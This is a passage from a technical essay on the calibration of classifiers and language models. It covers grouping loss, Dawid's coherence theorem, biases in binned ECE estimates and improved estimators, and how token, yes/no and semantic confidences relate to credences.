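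Q is usually unobservable, but Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, show how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide cases with the same confidence into regions and measure how much accuracy varies between regions. This leaves out variation within regions, so the true grouping loss can only be larger. They find the regions by training a decision tree on the activations in the network's second-to-last layer for half of the cases, then measure accuracy on the other half.

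Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, meaning that cases given the same confidence differed in how likely the classifier was to be right. Recalibrating the confidence did not remove it. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics that were new to it, but there was no evidence of any on the five it had trained on. Good calibration therefore doesn't always hide large differences between cases, but the risk is greater when the test cases are unlike the training data.

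Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B when each of 5,000 people was born and estimated its confidence from whether its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss for these questions was only 0.0021. This estimate is a lower bound on an average over all cases, so it can be tiny even when calibration is poor for some groups.

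On questions about who composed a song, ordinary recalibration cut the same model's calibration part from 0.038 to 0.002, while the estimated grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011. Chen and colleagues then used the model's internal activity to sort the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately. This reduced the estimated grouping loss to about 0 and improved the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.190.

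### What a coherent forecaster must expect

Someone who has credences can also ask which pools she should expect to be calibrated on. Dawid answers this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* for a forecaster whose credences obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making her next forecast. A tester selects some of the days, by any rule that uses only information the forecaster has when she makes the forecast. The rule might select days with a forecast near 0.7, or Mondays, or days that follow a wet day. Among the days selected up to day k, let p_k be the fraction on which it rains and π_k her average forecast. Dawid proves that if the selection never ends, she must give a probability of 1 to

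p_k − π_k → 0.

By a rain forecaster's own credences, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of 0 every day, whatever has happened before. She therefore considers a bet on rain at her own odds fair, and she must believe that no rule for choosing when to bet would make money in the long run. If she were answering questions instead, and could tell geography from medicine, she would have to expect to be calibrated in each subject.

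The theorem is about what the forecaster expects, and her expectations may be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane notes that a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and certain of none on every even-numbered day is coherent. Less extreme forecasters can also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others, and forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. If it rains on 80% of days after a wet day and 20% of days after a dry one, her forecasts settle near 0.5 and she is calibrated overall. But on days after a wet day her forecasts are 0.3 too low, although she was certain that they would be calibrated on those days too.

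Oakes (1985) shows that any forecasting rule is miscalibrated for some sequence of weather. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simple example in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. The partly random procedures that guarantee calibration can do so only because their version of the problem does not let the weather depend on the day's random draw. Belot also proves that every forecasting rule fails to be calibrated for "typical" sequences of weather, in a topological sense of the word, and doubts that it is rational for forecasters to be certain that they will be calibrated.

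Dawid was troubled by this too. If it has rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 0.3 chance of rain, it seems sensible for her to say 0.2 the next time she would have said 0.3. But if she is coherent, her new 0.3 already takes that record into account and needs no correction. Dawid concludes that a sensible forecaster must sometimes be incoherent. He sees no such difficulty for a statistical system, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can modify or discard it.

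A language model taking a fixed test usually gets no feedback between questions, so the theorem does not apply. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider a set of events that a person has no reason to tell apart. Without feedback, she expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose a student has learned all her geography from one book, and thinks the book is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate. Her credence in each answer should be 0.7. But on a long test she will get about 90% or about 50% right, so she knows in advance that she will look miscalibrated by about 0.2. Coherent credences can therefore be poorly calibrated on a fixed test.

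### Groups that the system can tell apart

Dawid's theorem suggests a compromise between testing only the overall average and testing every possible group. We might attribute credences to a system only if its numbers are calibrated in every group it can distinguish. The model that always outputs 0.7 would fail this test on medical questions if it could recognise them, but not otherwise.

If the model adds warnings to its medical answers and looks them up more often, but still gives each one a probability of 0.7, it seems to have information about its reliability that the number leaves out. The number is then probably not its full degree of confidence. Researchers can use the model's own classifications to look for groups of answers that it treats differently. When Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models in 2024, they included groups defined by yes/no labels that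 the model produced. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes this approach.

But being able to tell two groups apart doesn't mean knowing that they differ in reliability. The doctor who moved can tell which town she is in, but nobody has told her that the infection is rarer there. Her credence is still 0.6, even though it is miscalibrated in a group she can easily recognise. Similarly, a model might recognise medical questions without having any information that it answers them badly. If so, 0.7 could be a fair credence for both subjects.

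The proposal also demands too much if we take it literally. A language model can usually distinguish every question by its wording, so the groups would shrink to single questions, where only a confidence of 0 or 1 can match the outcome. A minimum group size avoids this, but that minimum depends on how much data the tester has, and it is hard to see why it should determine whether the model has credences.

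It is more useful to ask whether the system has information about the difference in reliability. One test is to ask how many of 100 geography questions it will get right. A coherent agent that assigns 0.7 to each answer must expect 70 correct answers on average, even without feedback. If the model predicts 90, its 0.7 is inconsistent with its own estimate of its reliability. If it predicts 70 for each subject, it may lack information about the difference.

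The experiments on grouping loss do not settle which of these is more common. They show that a network's internal activity separates questions it answers with different accuracy, but researchers used labelled answers to find out which questions it answers more accurately. The network may distinguish famous people from obscure ones without representing that it is less reliable about the obscure ones.

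Qwen3-8B's written reasoning seems closer to real doubt, since it sometimes compares two answers before choosing one. However, when Fedorova and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct, they showed it only the question and the answer, not the reasoning. The resulting number may therefore have fairly reflected the information the model had. A fairer test would include the reasoning and check whether the confidence fell. If it did not, that would be a good reason to doubt that the number is the model's credence, but not to conclude that the model has no credence.

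## Why binned estimates are biased

ECE is defined over a population of cases, but researchers only have a sample. If a program gives its confidence to four decimal places, few cases in the sample share the same confidence, so a confidence of 0.8137 may be compared with only a single right or wrong answer. Researchers usually divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and treat all the cases in a bin as if they had the same confidence. This makes an estimate possible but biases it in two ways. Errors inside a bin can cancel, which makes the estimate too low, and chance variation counts as error, which makes it too high.

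### A worked example

Suppose there are n cases in M bins. For bin m, let n_m be the number of cases, conf_m their average confidence and acc_m the fraction that are right. Then

binned ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

Here is the calculation for ten answers and five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty and contribute nothing.

| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
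|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 (wrong), 0.55 (right) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.62 (right), 0.66 (wrong), 0.72 (wrong), 0.76 (right) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.84 (right), 0.88 (right), 0.92 (wrong), 0.96 (right) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.136. The same answers give 0.282 with ten bins instead of five, and 0.414 with a separate bin for every answer.

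There is no standard number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) reports that fifteen bins of equal width were the most popular choice at the time, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses ten. The choice can matter even with thousands of questions. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.2's stated confidence on the MMLU test differed by about 13% of its value between ten bins and twenty.

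### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a program gives only two confidences, 0.82 and 0.88, equally often. When it gives 0.82 it is right 92% of the time, and when it gives 0.88 it is right 78% of the time. Each confidence is off by 0.10, so the true ECE is 0.10. But if both fall into a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are each 0.85, and the binned error is 0. Collecting more data would not help, because the two errors cancel when they are averaged within the bin.

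Kumar and colleagues prove that if we knew the exact average confidence and accuracy in every bin, the binned error would never be larger than the true error, however we drew the bins. This is because positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel when they are averaged within a bin. For the same reason, splitting a bin in two can raise this binned error but cannot lower it.

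They also show that, for any choice of bins and any program whose output varies continuously over the whole scale, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In this population, all the program's outputs lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens for the lower outputs and never happens for the higher ones, so each output is wrong by almost 0.5. The binned error is still 0 because the dividing point is placed so that the average output in each bin equals the frequency of the event there.

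No realistic program behaves like that, so Kumar and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real network. They took VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to choose the bins, and estimated the error on another 25,000. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins and higher with finer bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least double the 15-bin figure. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap, but ordinary ECE showed the same pattern on ImageNet. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the results for ordinary ECE were too uncertain to show whether the pattern held. Finer bins also add chance variation, so a rising estimate is good evidence of cancellation only when the sample is large or the estimate has been corrected for chance.

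### Chance variation that counts as error

Now suppose that a program is perfectly calibrated, and that a bin contains n cases, all with confidence p. Each answer is right with probability p, but the fraction that are right in the sample will rarely be exactly p. If the answers are independent, this fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It is roughly normally distributed unless n is small, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is therefore about

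√(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

The binned estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so a bin where accuracy is too high by chance cannot offset one where it is too low. If every bin has 20 cases and confidences near 0.5, a program with no calibration error will have an estimated ECE of about 0.09.

In the worked example the bins are much smaller. A perfectly calibrated model that gave those ten confidences would get an estimate of about 0.18 on average with the same five bins. The observed 0.136 is lower than that, so it is not evidence of miscalibration.

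Chance biases the estimate less when a program is badly calibrated. If its confidence is 0.3 too high in some bin, chance will sometimes make the observed gap 0.35 and sometimes 0.25, and these errors average out. If the true gap is 0, a chance error in either direction makes the observed gap larger.

Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this with simulations. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten trained image classifiers, used the curves to generate artificial data whose true calibration error they could calculate, and compared that error with the binned estimates. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, where the standard estimate was still off by as much as 2 percentage points in some simulations with 5,000 cases. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

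This can mislead engineers who use ECE to choose between methods. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues asked which of three recalibration methods (temperature scaling and two others) gave the lowest error. The standard estimate picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error in 3 cases out of 10, which is no better than guessing. Their own estimator picked it in 7, including those 3. Ten cases is a small sample, and the comparison somewhat favours their estimator, because both the estimator and all the curves they used to decide which method was best assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

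### The two biases together

The binned estimate can be higher or lower than the true error because its two biases have opposite signs. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) show this formally in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. The binned error in the population is no larger than the true error, but the estimate from a sample is, on average, at least as large as the binned error in the population.

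A binned estimate is sometimes right by accident. For the program that gives 0.82 and 0.88, a single bin with eight cases has an expected gap of about 0.10, which matches the true ECE but comes entirely from chance. With 800 cases the expected gap is about 0.01, so more data makes the estimate worse.

Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin. Futami and Fujisawa find that the best compromise is for the number of bins to grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases call for ten times as many bins. This assumes that accuracy changes only gradually as confidence changes. The best number of bins also depends on how gradually it changes, which researchers usually don't know. Even with the best number, halving the guaranteed limit on the estimate's error takes about eight times as many cases.

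### Better bins and corrections for chance

The simplest improvement is to use bins with equal numbers of cases, called equal-mass bins. Many image classifiers give most of their answers a confidence close to 1. Bins of equal width then put nearly all cases in the top bin, where errors can cancel, and leave so few in the lower bins that the measured accuracy there depends largely on chance. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tested, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences were more spread out. Equal-mass bins need no new assumption, but they reduce the two biases without eliminating them, and the analyst still has to choose how many bins to use.

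Binning is often unnecessary for the stated confidence of a language model. *Rescaling confidence* finds that most answers have one of two or three confidence values, such as 95 or 100. Researchers can then compare each value directly with the accuracy of the answers that have it, as the definition of calibration requires. Errors at different confidence levels cannot cancel, because all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Chance still affects the measured accuracy for values that the model rarely uses.

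The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, corrects for chance. It uses squared gaps and subtracts from each one an estimate of the part that chance contributes:

Σ_m (n_m/n) × [(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m)/(n_m − 1)].

In the top bin of the worked example, the squared gap is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the correction is 0.75 × 0.25/3 = 0.0625, so subtracting the correction makes the bin's contribution negative. The other two bins also contribute negative amounts, and the total is about −0.085. A true squared error cannot be negative, so this result is best read as no evidence of miscalibration in these ten answers.

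Kumar and colleagues prove that if the number of bins goes up a hundredfold, the debiased estimator needs only about ten times as many cases to stay equally accurate, while the uncorrected one needs about a hundred times as many. Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction formula, so they suggest simulating new accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much this raises the estimate, and subtracting the increase. This worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof that it always does. Both corrections assume that the cases are independent, and neither addresses cancellation. For the program with 0.82 and 0.88 in one bin, the debiased estimate would be close to 0 however many cases there were.

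Roelofs and colleagues proposed an estimator called the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number of bins for which accuracy never fell. In their realistic simulations, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator did better because the sweep tended to use too many bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its measurements of language models.

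The sweep assumes that a program is never less accurate when it is more confident, and that any dip in the data is sampling noise. Roelofs and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this of networks trained in the usual way to predict labels. It is less clear why the confidence a language model writes out should behave this way. The program with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 is a counterexample. With two bins, its accuracy would fall from 0.92 to 0.78 as confidence rises, so the sweep would go back to a single bin and miss the whole error.

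### Confidence intervals

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a range that should contain the true error 95% of the time, or at another chosen rate. The method uses a debiased estimate of the square of this error. The estimate's sampling error is distributed differently when the model is perfectly calibrated, so the range includes 0 only if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. For the classifier DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 7.54%, with an interval from 6.69% to 8.30%. After temperature scaling, the estimate was 1.05%, with an interval from 0% to 2.34%.

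Many researchers calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their data to see how much the estimate varies. Sun and colleagues find that these intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small. Their own method assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and that the test cases are independent of one another and of the training data.

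A language model may have seen the test questions in training, so it might not meet the last condition. Sun and colleagues tested an image network that had memorised its training images. As they replaced more of the test images with training images, the estimated error fell, reaching almost 0 when only training images were left. The network was well calibrated on those images because it was nearly always right and nearly certain of its answers, but this is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is on new images.

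They also tested the stated confidence of four small language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. The usual binned estimates, with 20 bins, were 37.26% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.02% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.20% for Qwen-3-14B. According to the new intervals, only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated, although all four estimates look like clear evidence of miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average estimate of about 7% if its 100 answers fell into five bins of 20 answers each, with confidences around 0.8.

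With only 100 questions, a model could have a substantial calibration error and still pass, so the other three models may not be well calibrated.

### Held-out cases and neighbouring cases

Two methods from 2026 avoid fixed bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into five parts and fits a curve to four of them that predicts accuracy from confidence. For each case in the remaining part, it checks only whether the curve is above or below the case's confidence h. The case counts as y − h if the curve is above and h − y if it is below, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results.

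Suppose the curve correctly indicates that 0.82 is too low and 0.88 is too high. The cases with 0.82 contribute 0.92 − 0.82 = 0.10 on average, and the cases with 0.88 contribute 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.10, so the expected estimate is 0.10, the true ECE. If the curve has the wrong direction for either group, that group contributes −0.10 instead, so a mistake in the curve can only lower the expected estimate. For a perfectly calibrated program, the expected estimate is 0 whatever the curve looks like, because the curve was fitted to other cases. So if the cases are independent, on average the method never overestimates the error. How much it underestimates depends on how often the curve has the right direction.

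Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 yes/no classifiers with between 915 and 10,177 test cases each. To know the true error, they trained a separate model to predict how often each classifier's outputs came true, then drew artificial outcomes using those predicted frequencies as the probabilities. Most of the estimators that used the same cases for fitting and testing overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. V-ECE's estimate was typically 84% of the true ECE.

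V-ECE's advantage over older methods was smaller than it appears from these numbers. Its overall accuracy was statistically tied with that of an ordinary binned estimate using 15 equal-mass bins, and estimators that fit and test on the same cases were better at ranking models by calibration. Most of the classifiers were very well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the results provide less evidence about large calibration errors.

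V-ECE is more useful for full-distribution calibration, where bins are impractical. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 possible answers, it was the most accurate of five estimators, and it typically recovered about 70% of the error when gaps were not squared. But a low estimate does not prove full-distribution calibration, because V-ECE may have missed the error. A reliable test can require exponentially many cases.

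The other method needs no curve. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by confidence, multiply each case's miss by that of the next case, and add up the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − hᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ₊₁).

If the program is perfectly calibrated, the misses of two neighbouring cases are independent and average 0, so their product averages 0 too. If confidence is 0.1 too low in some region, both misses average 0.1 there, and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared error. For the ten answers in the worked example, the result is −0.007, which again provides no evidence of miscalibration.

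The expected value of rankECE is never higher than the true squared error. It is lower by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls across the scale. With 1,000 cases and a V of 2, the shortfall is at most 0.003. rankECE therefore assumes that the gap does not rise and fall too much. The basic version also assumes that no two cases have exactly the same confidence, but Chatterjee and Barber extend it to allow ties. In tests on product reviews with four language classifiers, rankECE was closer to the true squared error than binned estimates were.

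The rankECE measure can also serve as a test of perfect calibration, which will detect any miscalibration given enough data. Because the test is so general, it is less sensitive to some simple errors than a more specific test. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidences close to 0.7, and all of them are 0.1 too high. A version of the test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this only about half the time. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would detect it almost every time, but would miss errors that cancel out.

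Every estimator needs some assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a known proof that if a model's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any number of cases, there are populations where the average estimate differs from the squared error by about 0.125 or more. Outputs that differ only slightly could have completely different accuracies, and a finite sample cannot rule this out. The proof does not apply to a model that uses only a few confidence values, because the accuracy at each value can then be estimated from repeated cases.

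### How much data a credence claim needs

A binned estimate of ECE can be low even when the true error is large, and a perfectly calibrated model can have a high estimate. Researchers therefore need to show that the estimate is close to the true error before using it as evidence for or against credences.

The bias can also penalize a model for distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Take two perfectly calibrated models that each answer 200 questions and are right 70% of the time. One always gives a confidence of 0.7. The other gives confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to 40 questions each. If each value has its own bin, the expected estimate of calibration error is about 0.026 for the first model and 0.054 for the second. The second model seems about twice as badly calibrated, although its numbers look more like degrees of confidence in particular answers.

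A few hundred questions are enough to detect only large calibration errors. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one language model's ECE on random subsets of 50 to 500 sentences from the same collection, and the results varied much more among the smaller subsets.

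A claim that a model is well calibrated requires a low upper end on the confidence interval for its calibration error, as well as a failure to detect an error. For DenseNet-40 after temperature scaling, the upper end was 2.34%, with a test set of about 10,000 images. That would support a claim that the squared version of the error is below 3%, and so is ordinary ECE, which is never larger. An interval from 0% to 15% would be compatible with perfect calibration but would hardly support the claim that a model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7.

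Studies should report the number of cases in each bin, how the bins were chosen, and an estimate that corrects for chance. Reporting what a perfectly calibrated model would have scored would also help. Researchers can find this by keeping the model's confidences, marking each answer right at random with a probability equal to its confidence, recalculating the estimate, and repeating this many times. Some papers already report more than one number. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) gives results for several binned and smooth estimators, along with measures of their uncertainty. Publishing the confidence and outcome for every question is best, because other people can then apply whichever estimator they trust.

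Each group for which someone claims calibration needs the required number of cases. If 10,000 questions are just enough to test a model overall, they are too few to test it on each of 39 subjects. Cases that depend on one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. A hundred questions about the same short passage may all be easy or all be hard for the same reason, and asking a model the same question a hundred times is not a hundred independent tests.

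## What is being calibrated in a language model

An iris classifier has a list of species, and every test of its calibration uses that list. A language model has only a vocabulary of tokens, so researchers who want to test its calibration on questions about films or brains have to decide what counts as one answer and what makes an answer correct. These decisions affect which proposition the resulting number could be a credence in.

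| Number | Proposition it might be a credence in | What researchers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | The next token in this text is "ten" | Confidence, top-label and classwise calibration |
| Answer frequency, with answers grouped by meaning | Fincher directed *Fight Club*, or the model's most common answer is right | Mostly confidence calibration |
| Stated confidence in a response | This answer is right | Calibration for a yes/no question |
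| Stated confidence before answering | The model would answer this question correctly | How close the number is to the model's success rate |

### Next tokens

The simplest choice is to treat each token as a class. Each case is then a passage cut off partway, and the correct answer is the token the writer put next. A single document can supply thousands of cases, and nobody has to label them. That is enough data to test confidence calibration and, for common tokens, top-label and classwise calibration, but there are too many classes to test full-distribution calibration. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, there is strong evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are typically calibrated on next tokens.

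Suppose a passage reads "How much of their brain do people use? They use", and 70% of writers continue with "ten" (for "ten per cent") while 30% continue with "all". The best possible predictor of this text gives "ten" 0.7 and "all" 0.3, and it is perfectly calibrated. But "ten" is false. If a tester collected a hundred myths that 70% of writers repeat, the predictor's calibration error would be 0 when measured against the text and 0.7 when measured against the facts. A stricter notion of calibration would not reveal the problem, because all of the predictor's probabilities match how often writers choose each continuation in every passage.

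The 0.7 does not show that the model believes the myth either. A neuroscientist who knows how often people repeat the myth could also give "ten" a probability of 0.7, while having a credence near 0 that the myth is true. Her two credences are consistent because one is about what people say and the other is about the brain.

Predicting the text is sometimes nearly the same as answering a question. If a passage contains a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:", a model that is calibrated about the next letter is also roughly calibrated about the right answer, provided that the writers of such passages nearly always give the right letter. A test of next-token calibration does not check whether they do.

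### From "Yes" to a credence

One way to turn token probabilities into a probability for a factual claim is to ask the model a yes/no question and use the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street consider and reject three rules for doing this. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives "Yes" 0.40, other affirmative tokens such as "sure" and "absolutely" 0.10 in total, "No" and its equivalents 0.10, "probably" 0.30, and irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" 0.10.

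| Principle | The credence is | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The probability of "Yes" | 0.40 | "Sure" affirms the proposition just as much as "Yes" does |
| Additive | The total for all affirmative tokens | 0.50 | The total for denials is 0.10, so the two sum to 0.60, not 1 |
| Normalised | The affirmative total divided by the total for affirmations and denials | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 | It leaves out "probably" |

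The normalised principle ignores "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to whether Fincher directed the film. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express attitudes, so by the same reasoning they should count. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include them, because each such word has both a probability that the model gives it and a degree of confidence that it expresses. If we decided that "probably" expresses a confidence of 0.7 and took an average, we would get (0.50 + 0.30 × 0.7)/0.90 = 0.79. But we would have no good reason to choose 0.7 or to combine the two numbers by averaging.

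How much this matters depends on how much probability such words receive. If "probably" and similar words together received only 0.01, averaging them in by any method would change the result by at most about 0.01. A prompt that asks for a one-word answer, yes or no, may keep their probability that low. The normalised principle could then be a good approximation, though not exactly right. Hofweber and colleagues' definition of a model's credence and the score that Fedorova and colleagues calculated from "True" and "False" are both versions of this principle.

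Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. A model may give "Yes" one probability after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and another after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Any principle that relies on one wording favours that wording arbitrarily. Averaging over many wordings would avoid this, but Keeling and Street reply that we would need a reason to think the average reveals a credence. People's answers also vary somewhat with wording, and we do not usually conclude that they have no credences. It seems fair to say that a model's credence is a little over 0.8 if its numbers range from 0.80 to 0.85, but there may be no single credence to find if they range from 0.3 to 0.9.

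None of the three principles deals with the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. If 70% of the web pages that raise the question say yes, a good predictor of those pages will give "Yes" a probability of about 0.7, however carefully we add up the probabilities of synonymous answers.

### Temperature and sampling

Temperature is a further difficulty because the user chooses it, and the same scores can give "Yes" a probability of 0.63, 0.75 or 0.90 depending on that choice. Keeling and Street prefer the temperature used in training because training corrected the model's predictions at that temperature.

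Keeling and Street extend the argument to how a program picks tokens. In a common method called top-p sampling, the program keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 and p is 0.7, the program keeps only "Yes", so the model outputs "Yes" every time. The answer frequency of 100% then reflects the threshold, not the model's confidence. Keeling and Street recommend setting p to 1, which keeps every token.

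Most users do not see models at these settings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a p of 0.95 and a limit of 20 candidate tokens. A temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of a "Yes" from 0.75 to about 0.86.

The argument for the training temperature works best for base models. Developers usually then train a base model to follow instructions and give answers people like, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of accurate predictions of text. After that, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what comes next, even at a temperature of 1.

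### Answers grouped by meaning

A model can give the same answer in different words. Suppose researchers ask a model 50 times who directed *Fight Club*, and it outputs "David Fincher" 20 times, "Fincher" 10 times, "It was directed by David Fincher" 5 times, "Quentin Tarantino" 10 times and "Sofia Coppola" 5 times. The most common string has a frequency of 0.4, but Fincher is the answer in 35 of the 50 samples, a frequency of 0.7.

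Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define semantic calibration by grouping answers in this way. They start with a function B that assigns each response to a class, which is normally its meaning. If p(z | x) is the probability that the model responds to question x with the text z, the probability of meaning k is

π_k(x) = the sum of p(z | x) over all texts z for which B(x, z) = k.

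The meaning with the highest total is the model's answer, and its total is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if it is confidence calibrated with meanings as the classes. This test does not check the 0.2 for Tarantino or the 0.1 for Coppola, and it pools questions regardless of their answers. It therefore tests credences in "my most common answer is right", and only indirectly tests credences about who directed a film.

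Measuring semantic calibration also requires choosing B, the rule for grouping answers. If a model gives the date of a film as "1999" in 25 samples, "October 1999" in 20 and "1998" in 5, its confidence in "1999" is 0.9 if the first two count as the same answer and 0.5 if they do not. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to decide which answers matched, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would count as the same answer. They point out that a model may be calibrated for one choice of B and not for another. We should expect this if the numbers are credences, since "the film came out in 1999" and "the film came out in October 1999" are different propositions. But it means that describing a model as "semantically calibrated" is incomplete unless we know the grouping.

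### Why a text predictor might be semantically calibrated

Training penalises a base model for giving low probability to the next token, but doesn't explicitly require its answer frequencies to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that the match is a by-product. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict better by making every wording of that answer less likely on those questions. Lowering their total probability to 0.6 would reduce its average logarithmic penalty by about 0.02 per question. If this adjustment were easy to learn, the model would probably have learned it during training.

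They prove that a model is perfectly confidence calibrated for a grouping B exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its penalty. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. Since the model writes one token at a time, it can make the adjustment only if it has information, before it starts writing, about how likely it is to end up with each meaning. It does not need information about which meaning is correct.

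This leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer immediately. Training that does not reward accurate prediction may break this calibration. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, because a model that has to work out an answer cannot easily predict the answer beforehand.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They asked the models to answer in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. They estimated calibration error with a version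 of ECE that replaces fixed bins with smooth averaging.

In more than 650 evaluations, the results largely fitted the predictions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in single words or in sentences, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, which is still a form of text prediction, were better calibrated than a version also trained to favour the responses people preferred.

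Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were *under*confident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 each give a different wrong answer, the most common answer has a frequency of only 0.6, but it is right on nearly every question of this kind. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter doesn't explain the underconfidence.

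Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by giving Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, how their own answers would be distributed. The models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated. This result supports the mechanism but does not establish it, because it is a correlation across about fifteen combinations of model and answer style on a single set of questions.

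The theory does not predict full-distribution calibration, because a model would have to learn far too many separate adjustments to match the frequencies for every possible vector. Nakkiran and colleagues think the theory could extend to slightly stronger notions than confidence calibration, such as top-label calibration, but they did not test these in their experiments.

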